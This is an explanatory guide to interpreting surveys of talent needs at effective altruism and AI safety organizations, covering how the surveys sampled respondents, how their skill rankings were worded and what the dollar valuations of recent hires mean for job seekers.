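# How to use surveys of organizations' talent needs when choosing a career in effective altruism or AI safety

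## What talent-need surveys are and who runs them

A talent-need survey is a questionnaire or set of interviews in which leaders or hiring managers say what skills or people their organization or field lacks. Two overlapping groups of organizations, in effective altruism and AI safety, have run such surveys since 2016. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Its organizations evaluate charities, make grants, study global problems and recruit new members. AI safety organizations try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some are nonprofits with fewer than ten staff, and others are teams inside companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

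People began asking leaders of organizations about their talent needs because the effective altruism movement changed its mind about what it lacked. *The career and the community* (2019), a blog essay, recalls that many people heard the movement's original message as being that it lacked money. Many of them went into earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the pay. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that from 2014 large funders, especially the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), moved into the problems the movement ranked highest, and demand for certain staff rose faster than the number of people able to do the work. 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* in November 2015. Nine months later it asked 16 organizations what they were missing,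 and it published their answers in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of* (2017).

### Terms

A talent gap is a skill shortage that organizations say holds back their work. A village whose only dentist has retired has a talent gap even though it has just one vacancy, because villagers with other skills can't fill it.

The average value of a group of staff is their total contribution divided by their number. Marginal value is what one more person adds, given everyone already there or available. Ten cooks at ten stoves may each average a hundred meals a night, while an eleventh cook, with no stove, adds hardly any.

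Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would fill a role about as well if a given person did not take it. For example, a cinema can replace a ticket seller within days, while a choir may take a year to replace its only bass.

Personal fit is how well a person would do in a role, compared with other people who might do it. For example, the fastest swimmer can be a worse swimming teacher than a slower, more patient swimmer.

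Fit and replaceability are hard to separate in practice. 80,000 Hours wrote in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) that an organization will pay little extra for someone only marginally better than the person it would otherwise have hired. The leaders who answer a survey can describe the role and the usual applicants, but they know nothing about the reader's own fit.

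### The surveys since 2016

From 2017, the main survey of effective altruist leaders took place at or around a yearly meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for a few dozen core members of the movement. The surveys are hard to trace because the meeting has had several names. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Meta Coordination Forum*, it began in 2016 as the Leaders Forum, became the Coordination Forum in 2020 and has been the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022. Organizers surveyed the attendees each time but published only some of the results. The entry lists no talent-need survey posts for 2021, 2022 or 2025.

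80,000 Hours wrote up the 2018 round in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) and compiled the 2019 questionnaire with CEA. Its *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it* includes a table from the 2020 round showing the traits that leaders most wanted in new members. In 2023, the survey of attendees asked how the movement should divide its resources, what it had learned in the past year, which mistakes it might be making, how it should relate to AI safety, and which projects people wanted to see. Justen, Base and Li of CEA separately asked AI safety experts which kinds of people their field most needed. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, designed the 2024 survey with CEA and 80,000 Hours and sent a shortened version to organizations outside the meeting.

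The AI safety surveys come from organizations that train or advise job seekers. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, began interviewing employers to match its training to their needs. yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a forum pseudonym) published the first round in May 2024, and MATS Research ran a second in late 2025. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours. BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI risk, published *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

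| Organizer or author | Fieldwork date | Respondents | Method | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | August 2016 | 16 organizations | Questionnaire | Skills; one talent-to-funding scale; price of the last hire |
| 80,000 Hours | August 2017 | 38 people | Questionnaire, mostly at the Leaders Forum | Skills; separate talent and funding scales; price of a recent hire |
| 80,000 Hours | June 2018 | 37 people, about two-thirds of those asked | Questionnaire, mostly at the Leaders Forum | Skills; separate talent and funding scales; price of a recent hire |
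| CEA and 80,000 Hours | Around 1 July 2019 | 33 of 56 people asked | Questionnaire to Leaders Forum invitees | Skills; separate talent and funding scales |
| Leaders Forum survey, in 80,000 Hours | 2020 | Not reported | Questionnaire | Scores for personal traits |
| Justen and colleagues | 2023 (published October) | 19 of 54 people asked | Questionnaire to AI safety experts | Groups the field needs more of |
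| yams and colleagues | Winter and spring 2024 | 31 interviews | Anonymous interviews of 30 to 120 minutes | Needs by type of employer |
| Rethink Priorities | 2024 (published January 2025) | 25 attendees, plus 7 from other organizations | Questionnaire, with 30 minutes set aside at the forum | Scores for skills and traits; price of a hire |
| Barnes | A few months before September 2025 | 38 people | Survey | People sought; qualities hardest to find |
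| MATS Research | October to December 2025 | 23 interviews | Interviews | Skills gaps; limits on hiring |
| BlueDot | Undated | 10 or more hiring managers | Conversations | Profiles sought |

Respondents may have answered a survey well before it was published. 80,000 Hours published answers from August 2016 seven months later and warned that some might already be out of date. The method also matters, because a questionnaire produces counts that readers can compare across skills, while MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews and says it is not quantitative.

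### Ranking skills, rating constraints and pricing a hire

Most of the surveys ask leaders to rank skills, and the meaning of the ranking depends on how the question is worded. In 2018, each respondent could pick up to six kinds of talent that their own organization would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need. Operations, the work of running an organization's hiring, budgets and offices, was picked 20 times for respondents' own organizations and 21 times for effective altruism as a whole. Government and policy expertise was picked 7 times for respondents' own organizations and 23 times for effective altruism as a whole. A policy specialist who saw only the total of 30, the same as for machine learning expertise, might have applied to the surveyed organizations, even though few of them wanted a policy specialist. 80,000 Hours could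 not tell whether respondents hoped such people would join governments, work on policy for outside bodies or found new organizations.

Philosophers came last, with 2 picks in one count and none in the other. 80,000 Hours suspected that most of the low scores reflected how many people in the community already had the skill. If so, the ranking measures marginal value, and another philosopher would add little to a community that already has many, even if the first few contributed a lot.

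In 2024, Rethink Priorities stopped asking respondents to pick six skills and had them score each skill from 1 to 7 instead. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0. Scoring lets respondents show how strongly they feel about each skill, but it no longer makes them choose between skills. Every personal trait on the 2024 list, from good judgement to creativity, scored above the midpoint, so those scores are of little help to a job seeker.

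Other questions ask how much a lack of people or money holds the organization back. The 2016 survey put both on one scale, from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding). The average was 2.1, or 1.6 when 80,000 Hours gave larger organizations more weight. From 2017, respondents rated the two separately from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding that year, and 2.8 and 1.5 in 2018. The single scale could not have shown that both had risen. Some organizations in the 2018 survey reported that neither held them back much, which would make sense if the real limit were, for example, the number of new staff their managers could supervise.

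A rating such as 2.8 has no unit, and respondents may differ over what counts as a 3. The 2019 questionnaire defined the ends of its 1-to-5 scales. A 5 for funding meant that the organization was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money, and a 5 for talent meant that it could get none of the people it needed to grow or was losing good ones. Average answers barely changed from 2018. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had also checked the ratings by asking how much more good an organization would do with twice the funding or with a pool of applicants twice as good. The median of 18 answers was 28% more for the funding and 40% more for the applicants. Like the ratings, this suggests that talent was the tighter constraint, but that funding was a considerable one too.

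In 2016 managers described themselves as shorter of talent than of funding, but they spent on average 12% of their time on fundraising and 9% on hiring. 80,000 Hours suggested that the organizations may have thought the right candidates did not exist, may have been putting too little into hiring, or may have put their effort into keeping existing staff, which the survey question probably didn't cover.

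In pricing questions, respondents state the sum of money that would make them indifferent between having a hire and having the money. In 2017, leaders considered a typical recent hire, junior or senior, and said how much compensation they would have needed if nobody could have hired that person for another three years. Answers were often in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in the millions for senior staff. The 2024 survey split the question into three. Leaders priced the difference between their first and second choice of applicant, the difference between filling a role and leaving it empty, and the value to the whole community of gaining a person with a typical hire's potential. The first of these is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring replaceability.

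An organization can give a high answer to a pricing question even if hiring isn't its top priority. The question is about someone who has already been selected and partly trained, whereas a new hiring round takes money and staff time and may end with a poor choice. 80,000 Hours concluded that keeping a recent hire can be worth more than looking for another, and listed confusing the two among nine misconceptions about talent gaps.

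### How 80,000 Hours dropped the general term "talent gaps"

That list appeared in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* on 12 November 2018. In April 2019 the nonprofit left its 2015 post and its 2017 and 2018 surveys online but added the same notice to the top of each. In the notice, 80,000 Hours admits that the term had caused confusion, refers readers to the clarification, and recommends talking instead about "specific skills and abilities that are important constraints on particular problems".

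The confusion hurt people looking for work. *The career and the community*, written a month before the notices went up, calls "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase. It says that talented people, especially recent graduates, acted on the message before they had on-the-job skills, could not find jobs at effective altruist organizations and became disillusioned with the movement.

80,000 Hours traced the mistake to the word "talent", which suggests that any generally able person can help. Usually an organization is looking for an unusual combination, and the rarity of the combination is why the post stays empty. So a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute. The word also insults those who miss out, since a rejected applicant may be extremely talented at something else. For AI safety the post named four needs in place of the general one:

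- machine learning researchers, ideally able to do field-defining work, who understand the safety problem
- operations staff who can run an academic institute or a nonprofit of under 50 people
- researchers who can sort out the basic questions of strategy and policy in a field that has not settled them
- people with the expertise and career record to hold influential government posts

Every group described, except the strategy and policy researchers, also had to understand the issues that AI's long-term development raises, which narrows those groups further.

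A shortage does little to improve a given applicant's odds, according to arithmetic in the same post. A typical application process accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, so an organization three times keener than average to hire would still accept only 3 to 30%. Raising pay is a weaker remedy than it looks, because fairness may require raising everyone's pay. If ten staff earn equal salaries and all get a 10% raise to attract an eleventh at the same new rate, the raises cost one old salary in total and the newcomer costs 1.1, so the extra person costs 2.1 old salaries.

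80,000 Hours kept one precise sense of the phrase, in which an organization is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. In a footnote to the post, 80,000 Hours notes a weakness in this definition. Suppose one organization needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organizer, each hire would add the same value, and neither organization is very short of money. Good candidates for the chief operating officer job could earn, and so donate, far more elsewhere than good candidates for the organizer job could. The second organization therefore counts as more talent constrained, although its need for its hire is no greater.

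Survey organizers still use the word "talent". Rethink Priorities called the version it sent to other organizations in 2024 the Talent Needs Survey, and Barnes says his results come from an "AI safety talent survey". But he reports that employers had trouble finding specific kinds of people: chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field.

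## Checking who answered and what shaped their answers

How much a job seeker can rely on a talent-need survey depends on whom the organizers invited and who replied. It also depends on what the respondents knew first-hand, what they stood to gain from their answers, and how long they thought about the questions.

### Invitations and replies

For its 2017 and 2018 surveys, 80,000 Hours tried to include at least one person from every organization that had full-time staff and was founded by people who identified strongly with effective altruism. The rule left out some charities that members of the movement donate to, such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

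Of the 37 people who answered in 2018, 32 worked at 20 organizations that 80,000 Hours named. Four were from Open Philanthropy, three from 80,000 Hours, and only one from GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, mainly in global health. Nine of the organizations employed 21 of the respondents. Those 21 people could have made all 20 picks for operations as a need of the respondent's own organization, so the picks could have come from nine employers rather than 20.

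Another 18 people did not fill in the questionnaire. If all 37 respondents answered the skills question, the 23 who picked government and policy expertise for the movement as a whole made up 62%. That share would have been 42% if the missing 18 had answered and none had picked it, and 75% if they had all picked it. The true figure is probably not close to either end. But leaders who aren't hiring have less reason to fill in a form about hiring, which would make the published needs look greater than they are. In 2017 only six people did not answer, and 80,000 Hours replaced them where necessary with the next most senior person at the same organization.

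A high response rate doesn't help if the invitations were skewed. In a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement of the 2017 results, Jacy Reese, who worked at the Sentience Institute and had taken the survey, counted 14 respondents at organizations that support or direct the movement itself, 12.5 at organizations concerned with the far future, 3 in poverty and 1.5 in animal welfare. Work on the far future is a newer field, so more of its organizations have effective altruist founders, and selecting organizations by that criterion favours it. 80,000 Hours replied that any definition leaves borderline cases and that it had listed the organizations near the start of the article. Reese answered that most readers won't work out the qualifications for themselves.

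The same argument recurred at greater length over the 2019 survey, which Gertler (2019) wrote up for CEA in *EA Leaders Forum*. A CEA organizer listed many possible guests, some suggested by outside advisers. She and two colleagues voted yes, no or maybe on each name, and she chose the final 58. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the resulting group leaned heavily towards longtermists, who give high priority to protecting people in the distant future and often work on AI risk or pandemics. One commenter estimated that about half the respondents worked in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group included few people from poverty charities and somewhat more, but still not many, from animal charities.

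CEA agreed that the event skewed longtermist, but said it had invited someone from three of the seven organizations the commenter had listed as missing. These people had either not come or not answered. CEA would not name the organizations because at least one had asked for privacy, and a commenter thought this did not justify the loss of transparency. CEA's executive director also conceded that the invitation list probably reflected the staff's own networks in part, that "Leaders Forum" was probably the wrong name, and that readers should change their minds less in response to the results than the post's framing had suggested.

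Most of this dispute was about which causes deserve money, but a survey that over-represents some causes also over-represents the skills those causes need. In 2018, experts on the developing world received two picks in the own-organization count, but only two respondents worked on poverty. The low score is therefore almost no evidence of whether poverty charities want such experts.

In 2024 the organizers chose the 25 attendees with a particular focus on decisions about effective altruism's branding and funding. Rethink Priorities warned that this focus may have influenced one result, in which the median respondent rated outreach to very wealthy people 7.5 times as valuable as outreach to students at the top 20 universities. The high scores for media and public engagement skills could have the same cause. A companion survey was meant to add the views of other organizations, but it drew only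 seven replies, of which six covered skills and five covered the value of a hire. These replies can show that a need exists outside the forum, but there are too few to show how common it is.

Results are also hard to compare across years because the attendees change. Attendees in 2024 were less inclined than those in 2023 to promote AI safety above other effective altruist ideas, with the average falling by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities cautioned that the drop might reflect a change in who attended rather than a change in people's views.

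MATS Research chose which organizations to interview based on its own understanding of the field, and it held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. A policy specialist should therefore put less weight on its conclusions than a machine learning engineer should.

### First-hand knowledge and opinion

In 2018 leaders' picks for their own organizations often differed from their picks for effective altruism as a whole, as these rows show:

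| Skill | Picks for "my organization" | Picks for "EA as a whole" |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 11 | 19 |
| Founder and entrepreneur skills | 9 | 14 |
| Government and policy experts | 7 | 23 |
| Marketing and outreach | 7 | 1 |
| Web development | 6 | 0 |

Leaders know which work isn't getting done at their own organization, and they have usually seen the applications for its last vacancy. When they answer for the whole movement, they are mostly guessing about employers whose applicants they have never met. This guesswork matters most in the row for government and policy experts. At least 16 people must have called policy expertise a need of the movement but not of their own organization. Many of the jobs they had in mind may have been in governments, and no government department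 took part in the survey.

The 16 may still have been right. A leader can see that governments will make important decisions about AI and that few people in the movement understand how governments work. But this is a view about strategy, and it doesn't show whether a ministry or a think tank is short of applicants. A reader drawn to policy by the figure of 23 should ask people who hire for policy jobs about that.

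The bottom rows show the opposite pattern. Six respondents wanted web developers for their own organizations, but nobody listed web development among the movement's needs. A web developer who looked only at the movement-wide column would have missed this demand.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked only which skills would be most valuable to recruit "across the EA movement". The score of 6.8 for leadership and strategy therefore reflects respondents' opinions about the movement, and there is no score for their own organizations to compare it with.

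Some respondents, such as staff at the funder Open Philanthropy, are better placed than others to judge the whole movement because they see the plans and budgets of many organizations. Readers can't give their answers more weight in the 2017 and 2018 surveys, because most respondents asked for anonymity and 80,000 Hours could not publish individual replies. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked about the benefits of a larger hiring pool, meaning benefits to the world, but some respondents considered only their own organization.

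### What respondents and publishers gain

Reporting a shortage may bring a leader more applicants. The 2017 and 2018 questionnaires included a question that invited requests, about how 80,000 Hours could help organizations find people. "We desperately need top-notch operations people," one leader wrote in 2017. Another asked in 2018 for the names of "awesome programmers". Both needs may have been real, but employers have little reason to be careful about overstating a need. They lose only a little reading time when an unsuitable person applies, while the applicant may have spent a year preparing.

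Leaders may also overrate the people they have hired, because they chose them and would find it awkward to write that a colleague is easy to replace. A member of Rethink Priorities' survey team, replying to comments on the 2024 results, guessed that if the high valuations of hires are misleading, it is more likely because leaders wanted to give a socially acceptable answer than because the question confused them.

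The publishers have interests too. 80,000 Hours invited readers of both the 2017 and 2018 write-ups to use its job board and one-on-one advice, and it supplied three of the respondents to each survey. BlueDot runs courses that a newcomer may sign up for after reading about a shortage. MATS Research wrote that fellowships such as its own are crucial hiring pipelines, and ended its report by asking for donations to its next programmes.

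Training organizations are most tempted to exaggerate the talent shortage to donors, who will pay for training only if they believe that the field needs the graduates. They probably don't exaggerate it to attract applicants, because they already have plenty. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes in 2026.

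However, these organizations know more than almost anyone else about hiring in their fields, and mistakes hurt them. For example, if MATS misjudges what employers want, its graduates will struggle to find work. yams and colleagues wrote that relying on a few people's sense of such a large field could lead to "significant missteps".

Readers can test a publisher's honesty by looking for findings it would rather not report. yams and colleagues wrote that few organizations wanted people who create new research agendas, although many MATS applicants hoped to do that. They also wrote that ordinary work experience often trains research managers well enough without special programmes. MATS Research reported a complaint that three-month fellowships are often too short to show who can work independently. Findings like these deserve more trust than a finding that the field needs more fellowships.

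A well-intentioned report can still be inaccurate. When a reader asked how well the 2024 MATS report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked. Its impression was that the main categories were still sound but the emphasis was shifting.

### Time to think and outside influence

80,000 Hours expected that many people had answered the hard questions in 2017 quickly and intuitively. It had some evidence for this, since many respondents inverted their answers to one of the trickier questions, writing, for example, that one thing was a tenth as valuable as another when they meant ten times as valuable. In 2024 respondents had 30 minutes to answer questions ranging from their funding needs to the ideal number of visitors to the movement's websites, and two said afterwards that they had felt rushed. One would have preferred working groups for the questions about the monetary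 value of talent, and suggested asking the same thing in several ways to check for contradictions. Rethink Priorities liked the idea of repeated questions but noted that people already found the survey too long.

Rushed answers are less reliable for some questions than for others. A manager who has failed for a year to find a finance director can say so in seconds. Predicting whether the movement will need economists more than biologists in five years is much harder, and a respondent who answers quickly may do little more than repeat something they recently heard.

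The picks for operations may show this happening. They rose from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018 across the two columns. In its 2017 write-up, 80,000 Hours said that people undervalued operations work and that it planned to write more about it. By the time it published the 2018 results, it had produced an article and two podcast episodes on the subject. The rise could mean that organizations needed more operations staff, or that leaders had operations in mind because 80,000 Hours kept bringing it up.

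Interviews give people longer to think. After the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours considered interviewing fewer people and discussing their answers with them until they settled on a view. When yams and colleagues interviewed employers for MATS in 2024, they had time to ask what an employer meant by "research experience". The drawback is that interviewers decide what to write down. The MATS interviewers published what they call a distilled consensus and attributed none of it to particular people or organizations, so a reader can't tell how many employers held each opinion.

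### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Researchers usually defend an uneven sample by counting the answers again with different weights. 80,000 Hours weighted answers by budget in 2017. If an organization had 20% of the total budget and two of its staff answered a question, each answer counted for 10%. If only one person answered, as could happen with GiveWell, that answer counted for the full 20%.

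The weighting made little difference to most results. Without it, the average estimate was that doubling funding would do 36% more good and doubling the quality of applicants would do 48% more. With it, the figures were 28% and 49%, which widened the gap. The average price of a senior hire changed more, rising from $7.6 million to $12.8 million with weighting, but much of that increase came from a single extreme answer. Excluding that answer, the average was $3.6 million unweighted and $4.1 million weighted.

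The budget weights had taken more time than any other part of the analysis, and 80,000 Hours dropped them in 2018. To check whether its uneven sample explained the leaders' preference for long-term causes, it gave each organization one vote and split it among that organization's respondents. None of its conclusions changed substantially.

These checks address the risk that a few large or well-represented organizations dominated the results, but they can't supply the views of people who never answered. Weighting can even make the results less accurate when one hurried reply represents a fifth of the total budget.

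Weighting also can't make shared opinions independent. Reese gave the example of two people who favour the far future because they have read the same calculation of how many people could one day live. They count as two votes but rely on one argument. Reese suggested that surveys ask leaders to weigh the arguments themselves, or to say what they would think if they had never heard their colleagues' views.

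80,000 Hours also tried asking different people, which is better than reweighting. In 2018 it contacted 20 people at GiveWell or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended, and 13 replied. All 20 had considered themselves effective altruists before taking their jobs, so they were still not typical charity staff.

Nine of them rated how much a lack of talent or money held their organization back. Their ratings averaged 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting one point to match the main survey's 0-to-4 scale gives 2.6 and 1.6, close to the main survey's 2.8 and 1.5. The six who put a dollar value on a recent senior hire gave a median of $275,000, against $3 million in the main survey. Both comparisons are uncertain because so few people answered, but the finding that organizations lacked talent more than money matched the main survey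 much better than the dollar figures did.

80,000 Hours did not publish a ranking of skills from this group's answers, and the ranking is the part most job seekers use. However, one respondent commented that management and operations skills were the scarcest in animal welfare, which matches the top of the main table.

### How far the 2019 leaders spoke for the movement

Another defence of the leaders' surveys is that the leaders who responded thought much like other committed members of the community. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020), Todd, of 80,000 Hours, compared the 2019 leaders with respondents to that year's EA Survey. Anyone can fill in the EA Survey, and critics of the leaders' surveys often cited it as a better guide to the movement's views.

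Respondents to the EA Survey rated their own engagement from 1 to 5. About 450 of 2,100 chose 5, which meant heavy involvement, such as helping to lead a local group or working at an effective altruist organization. Todd guessed that only about 40% of engaged members had taken the survey, which would put the whole group at around 1,000. Of those who chose 5, 48% named a long-term cause as the most important, 24% named a near-term cause such as global health, and 28% named work on the movement itself or on choosing between causes. On average, the leaders wanted to give these areas 54%, 24% and 20% of the movement's resources.

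When Todd added the people who chose 4, the long-term share fell to 43% and the near-term share rose to 33%. The two groups together made up a little under half of those who answered, so Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged half of the movement fairly well. People who chose 3 most often put global poverty first, followed by climate change. Todd thought the real divide was between this middle group and the core.

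Todd raised two problems with his own comparison. The leaders had divided resources among causes, while the EA Survey had asked for a single top cause. A person can think a cause is second best and still want to fund it. The argument may also be circular, because working at an effective altruist organization counts towards a 5, and people who aren't already longtermists may struggle to get such jobs.

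A commenter added that the core may have come to match the leaders partly because people who disagreed with them left. Todd accepted that this might be a factor. There is also evidence that people changed their minds. Rethink Priorities found that among EA Survey respondents who had switched causes, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. But people who have left the movement rarely fill in its surveys, so these figures don't show how many left.

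Even if Todd is right, the match is about causes, so it doesn't tell us whether the skills rankings are accurate. Committed members may agree with the leaders about AI risk without having any experience of hiring. The comparison is useful to readers who share the core's priorities, because it suggests that the surveyed leaders want to solve the same problems. Someone who wants to work on malaria would learn more by asking a few malaria charities which jobs they struggle to fill.

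## Reading the dollar values leaders put on recent hires

The most discussed numbers in the 2017 and 2018 surveys are the amounts that leaders said would make up for losing a recent hire. In 2018 the median for a senior hire was $3 million. The leaders were valuing a colleague they had already picked and trained, and they stated that value in extra donations, which some of their organizations may not have needed. The figure is therefore not the value of getting a job at one of these organizations, though a job seeker could easily read it that way.

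### The wording of the question

80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2018 to think of a typical recent hire, either senior or junior. It then asked how much money, paid immediately, would exactly make up for that person being unable to work "for you or anyone" for three years.

A typical recent hire was chosen over the other applicants and has had some training. For senior hires, leaders typically had in mind chief executives, founders, and directors of operations or research. For junior hires, they typically had in mind research assistants, events organizers, administrators and web developers. A recent graduate can therefore ignore the dollar values for senior hires.

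The compensation would come on top of the organization's budget, and 80,000 Hours noted that leaders would have answered differently if they'd had to find the money within it. A manager might turn down a new gift of $450,000 to keep a research assistant, yet refuse to cut $450,000 of other work to keep them. 80,000 Hours also didn't get leaders to consider other uses of the donor's money or the employee's time. It concluded that the figures were higher than a funder should be willing to pay.

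The words "or anyone" mean that the person would do no useful work anywhere for three years. If an administrator moves from one charity to another, the second charity gains what the first loses, but here nobody gains. Leaders who took the words literally would have counted the loss to the world, while those who skimmed them would have counted only the loss to their own organization. Leaders also had to decide whether to imagine a replacement. With a good one, the loss is the difference between the two people's work plus the effort of finding the second person. If the job stayed unfilled, the loss is everything the first person would have done, minus their salary and the time spent managing them.

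The sum covers three years, so $3 million is $1 million a year, and the junior median of $450,000 is $150,000 a year.

80,000 Hours printed the 2017 and 2018 answers in one table under the 2018 wording, but the 2017 question was different. In 2017, leaders imagined that the person had become available for hire three years later than they really did, so the organization would never have trained them and would have hired someone else or left the post empty. In 2018, leaders imagined losing someone they had already trained, which is normally a bigger loss.

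80,000 Hours' summary of the 2018 results said that organizations would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right person in a junior role three years earlier, and over a million for a senior role. The 2018 respondents had not answered that question, which is closer to the one asked in 2017. The error matters to job seekers because "the right person, three years earlier" sounds like a description of an applicant.

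### What leaders answered

| Type of hire | Year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $8,200,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior | 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $7,400,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Junior | 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior | 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $3,210,000 |

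These figures come from the 2018 report. 80,000 Hours' 2017 report gave slightly lower means for that year, $7.6 million and $1.2 million.

The median dollar value leaders put on a senior hire tripled between the two surveys, while the mean fell by about a tenth. Senior staff therefore seem to have become either far more valuable or slightly less valuable, depending on which figure you look at.

A few enormous answers can determine a mean. The mean for a junior hire in 2017 was higher than the 90th percentile, so about nine in ten leaders gave a figure below it. For a senior hire that year, one extreme answer made up more than half of the sum of all answers. If 24 people replied, that answer must have been around $100 million.

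In 2018, nine of the 27 leaders would have wanted at least $10 million to give up a senior hire, and seven of the 26 would have wanted at least $1 million to give up a junior one, so the high answers didn't come from a single outlier. The median is still a better guide for a job seeker to what a typical leader thought, because a job seeker doesn't know which organizations gave the highest figures or whether to trust them. A funder who knew which organizations they were, and trusted them, would have reason to care about the mean.

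The spread may be more useful to a job seeker than either. In 2018 the 90th percentile was about 50 times the 10th percentile for both senior and junior hires. At the low end, $60,000 over three years is $20,000 a year, which many well-paid professionals could donate. So some leaders valued a junior colleague about as much as one committed donor, but the published figures don't show which leaders.

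### Pricing a person new to the community

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone to the community immediately. 80,000 Hours described five people, four of them by the job they could get. Eighteen leaders answered.

| Person added | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute | $190,000 | $1,430,000 | $3,950,000 | $10,000,000 |
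| Senior security staffer in the US government, working on AI | $450,000 | $2,500,000 | $11,830,000 | $21,500,000 |
| AI technical safety researcher at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $350,000 | $2,500,000 | $3,290,000 | $8,200,000 |
| Policy researcher on biological catastrophes at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,800,000 |
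| Capable generalist who speaks Chinese and is about to study public policy in China | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,130,000 | $5,900,000 |

In this question, leaders were valuing a whole career, since the person would otherwise not exist. 80,000 Hours therefore expected higher figures than in the question about three years' absence. But the median for a technical safety researcher was $2.5 million, less than the $3 million leaders wanted for going three years without a senior colleague. Seniority may explain part of the gap. Leaders may also have thought harder about what else Open Philanthropy could do with its money than about what their own organization would do with a windfall.

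The answers are hard to interpret because leaders may have made different assumptions about what else the money could fund. According to 80,000 Hours, some may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would take the payment out of that year's spending on effective altruism and the long-term future. Others may have assumed that it would come out of the foundation's last and least valuable grants, perhaps global health spending thirty years from now.

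The same survey shows how much a hire's dollar value could depend on where the money would otherwise go. Leaders compared donations to four funds, with the fund for the effective altruism community set at 100. The median answers were 167 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 5 for the global development fund. If a leader with exactly those views thinks a researcher is worth $2.5 million of grants for the long-term future, they should think the same researcher is worth more than $80 million of global development grants, because they believe each dollar of those grants does much less good.

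### Why organizations that prized their staff hired so few

80,000 Hours announced the results in *Survey of EA org leaders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2018. Several commenters could not reconcile the dollar figures with the hiring they had seen. If a junior hire is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, an organization should presumably hire as many as it can. But the organizations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year, and had turned away applicants who looked qualified.

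Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities wrote that he'd had no problem finding junior staff for three organizations and was turning down strong senior applicants too. He felt short of money and management capacity, and was wary of growing too quickly. He saw no need to trade hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. He wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, better at attracting applicants, or wrong about how good his applicants were. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, a nonprofit that works on global poverty, reported the same experience that December. He said he was confident he could get high-quality candidates if he had more money.

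80,000 Hours replied within days, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018). It explained the high values partly by the difference between keeping a good colleague and starting an uncertain search for a new one. The surveyed groups were also small, mostly with under 30 staff. If such a group limits how fast it grows, it has only a few places to fill each year, so it will care a great deal about who gets them and still reject reasonable applicants. Managers also worry that one disgruntled employee could undo the work of several good ones.

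The staff member who wrote the question explained in the comments that he had asked about past hires because leaders would struggle to remember what they had expected of someone before hiring them, and to predict how future searches would go. He conceded that this framing was "probably a mistake", because the values of past and future hires differ much more than most readers understood.

Organizations with money to spend do hire slowly. GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* reports that outsiders had for years asked its staff why it didn't hire more people if it could afford them, and that the staff answered, "We're trying." Open Philanthropy made hiring research analysts a top priority for 2018. It announced the jobs in February and, according to *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, had hired five people by December.

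Critics also asked why pay had not risen. A reviewer quoted in agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a personal blog post, pointed out that a shortage exists only at a given price, so a claim that researchers are scarce means little unless someone says what the jobs pay. 80,000 Hours had asked leaders a version of this question in 2017. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. Another thought that people with the right qualifications "just don't really exist". A third said the difficulty was more in coming to trust and train people than in a shortage of people who could eventually do the work. If the third leader was right, higher pay would attract more applicants but wouldn't help the organization train them or come to trust them.

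#### The dispute over managers' time

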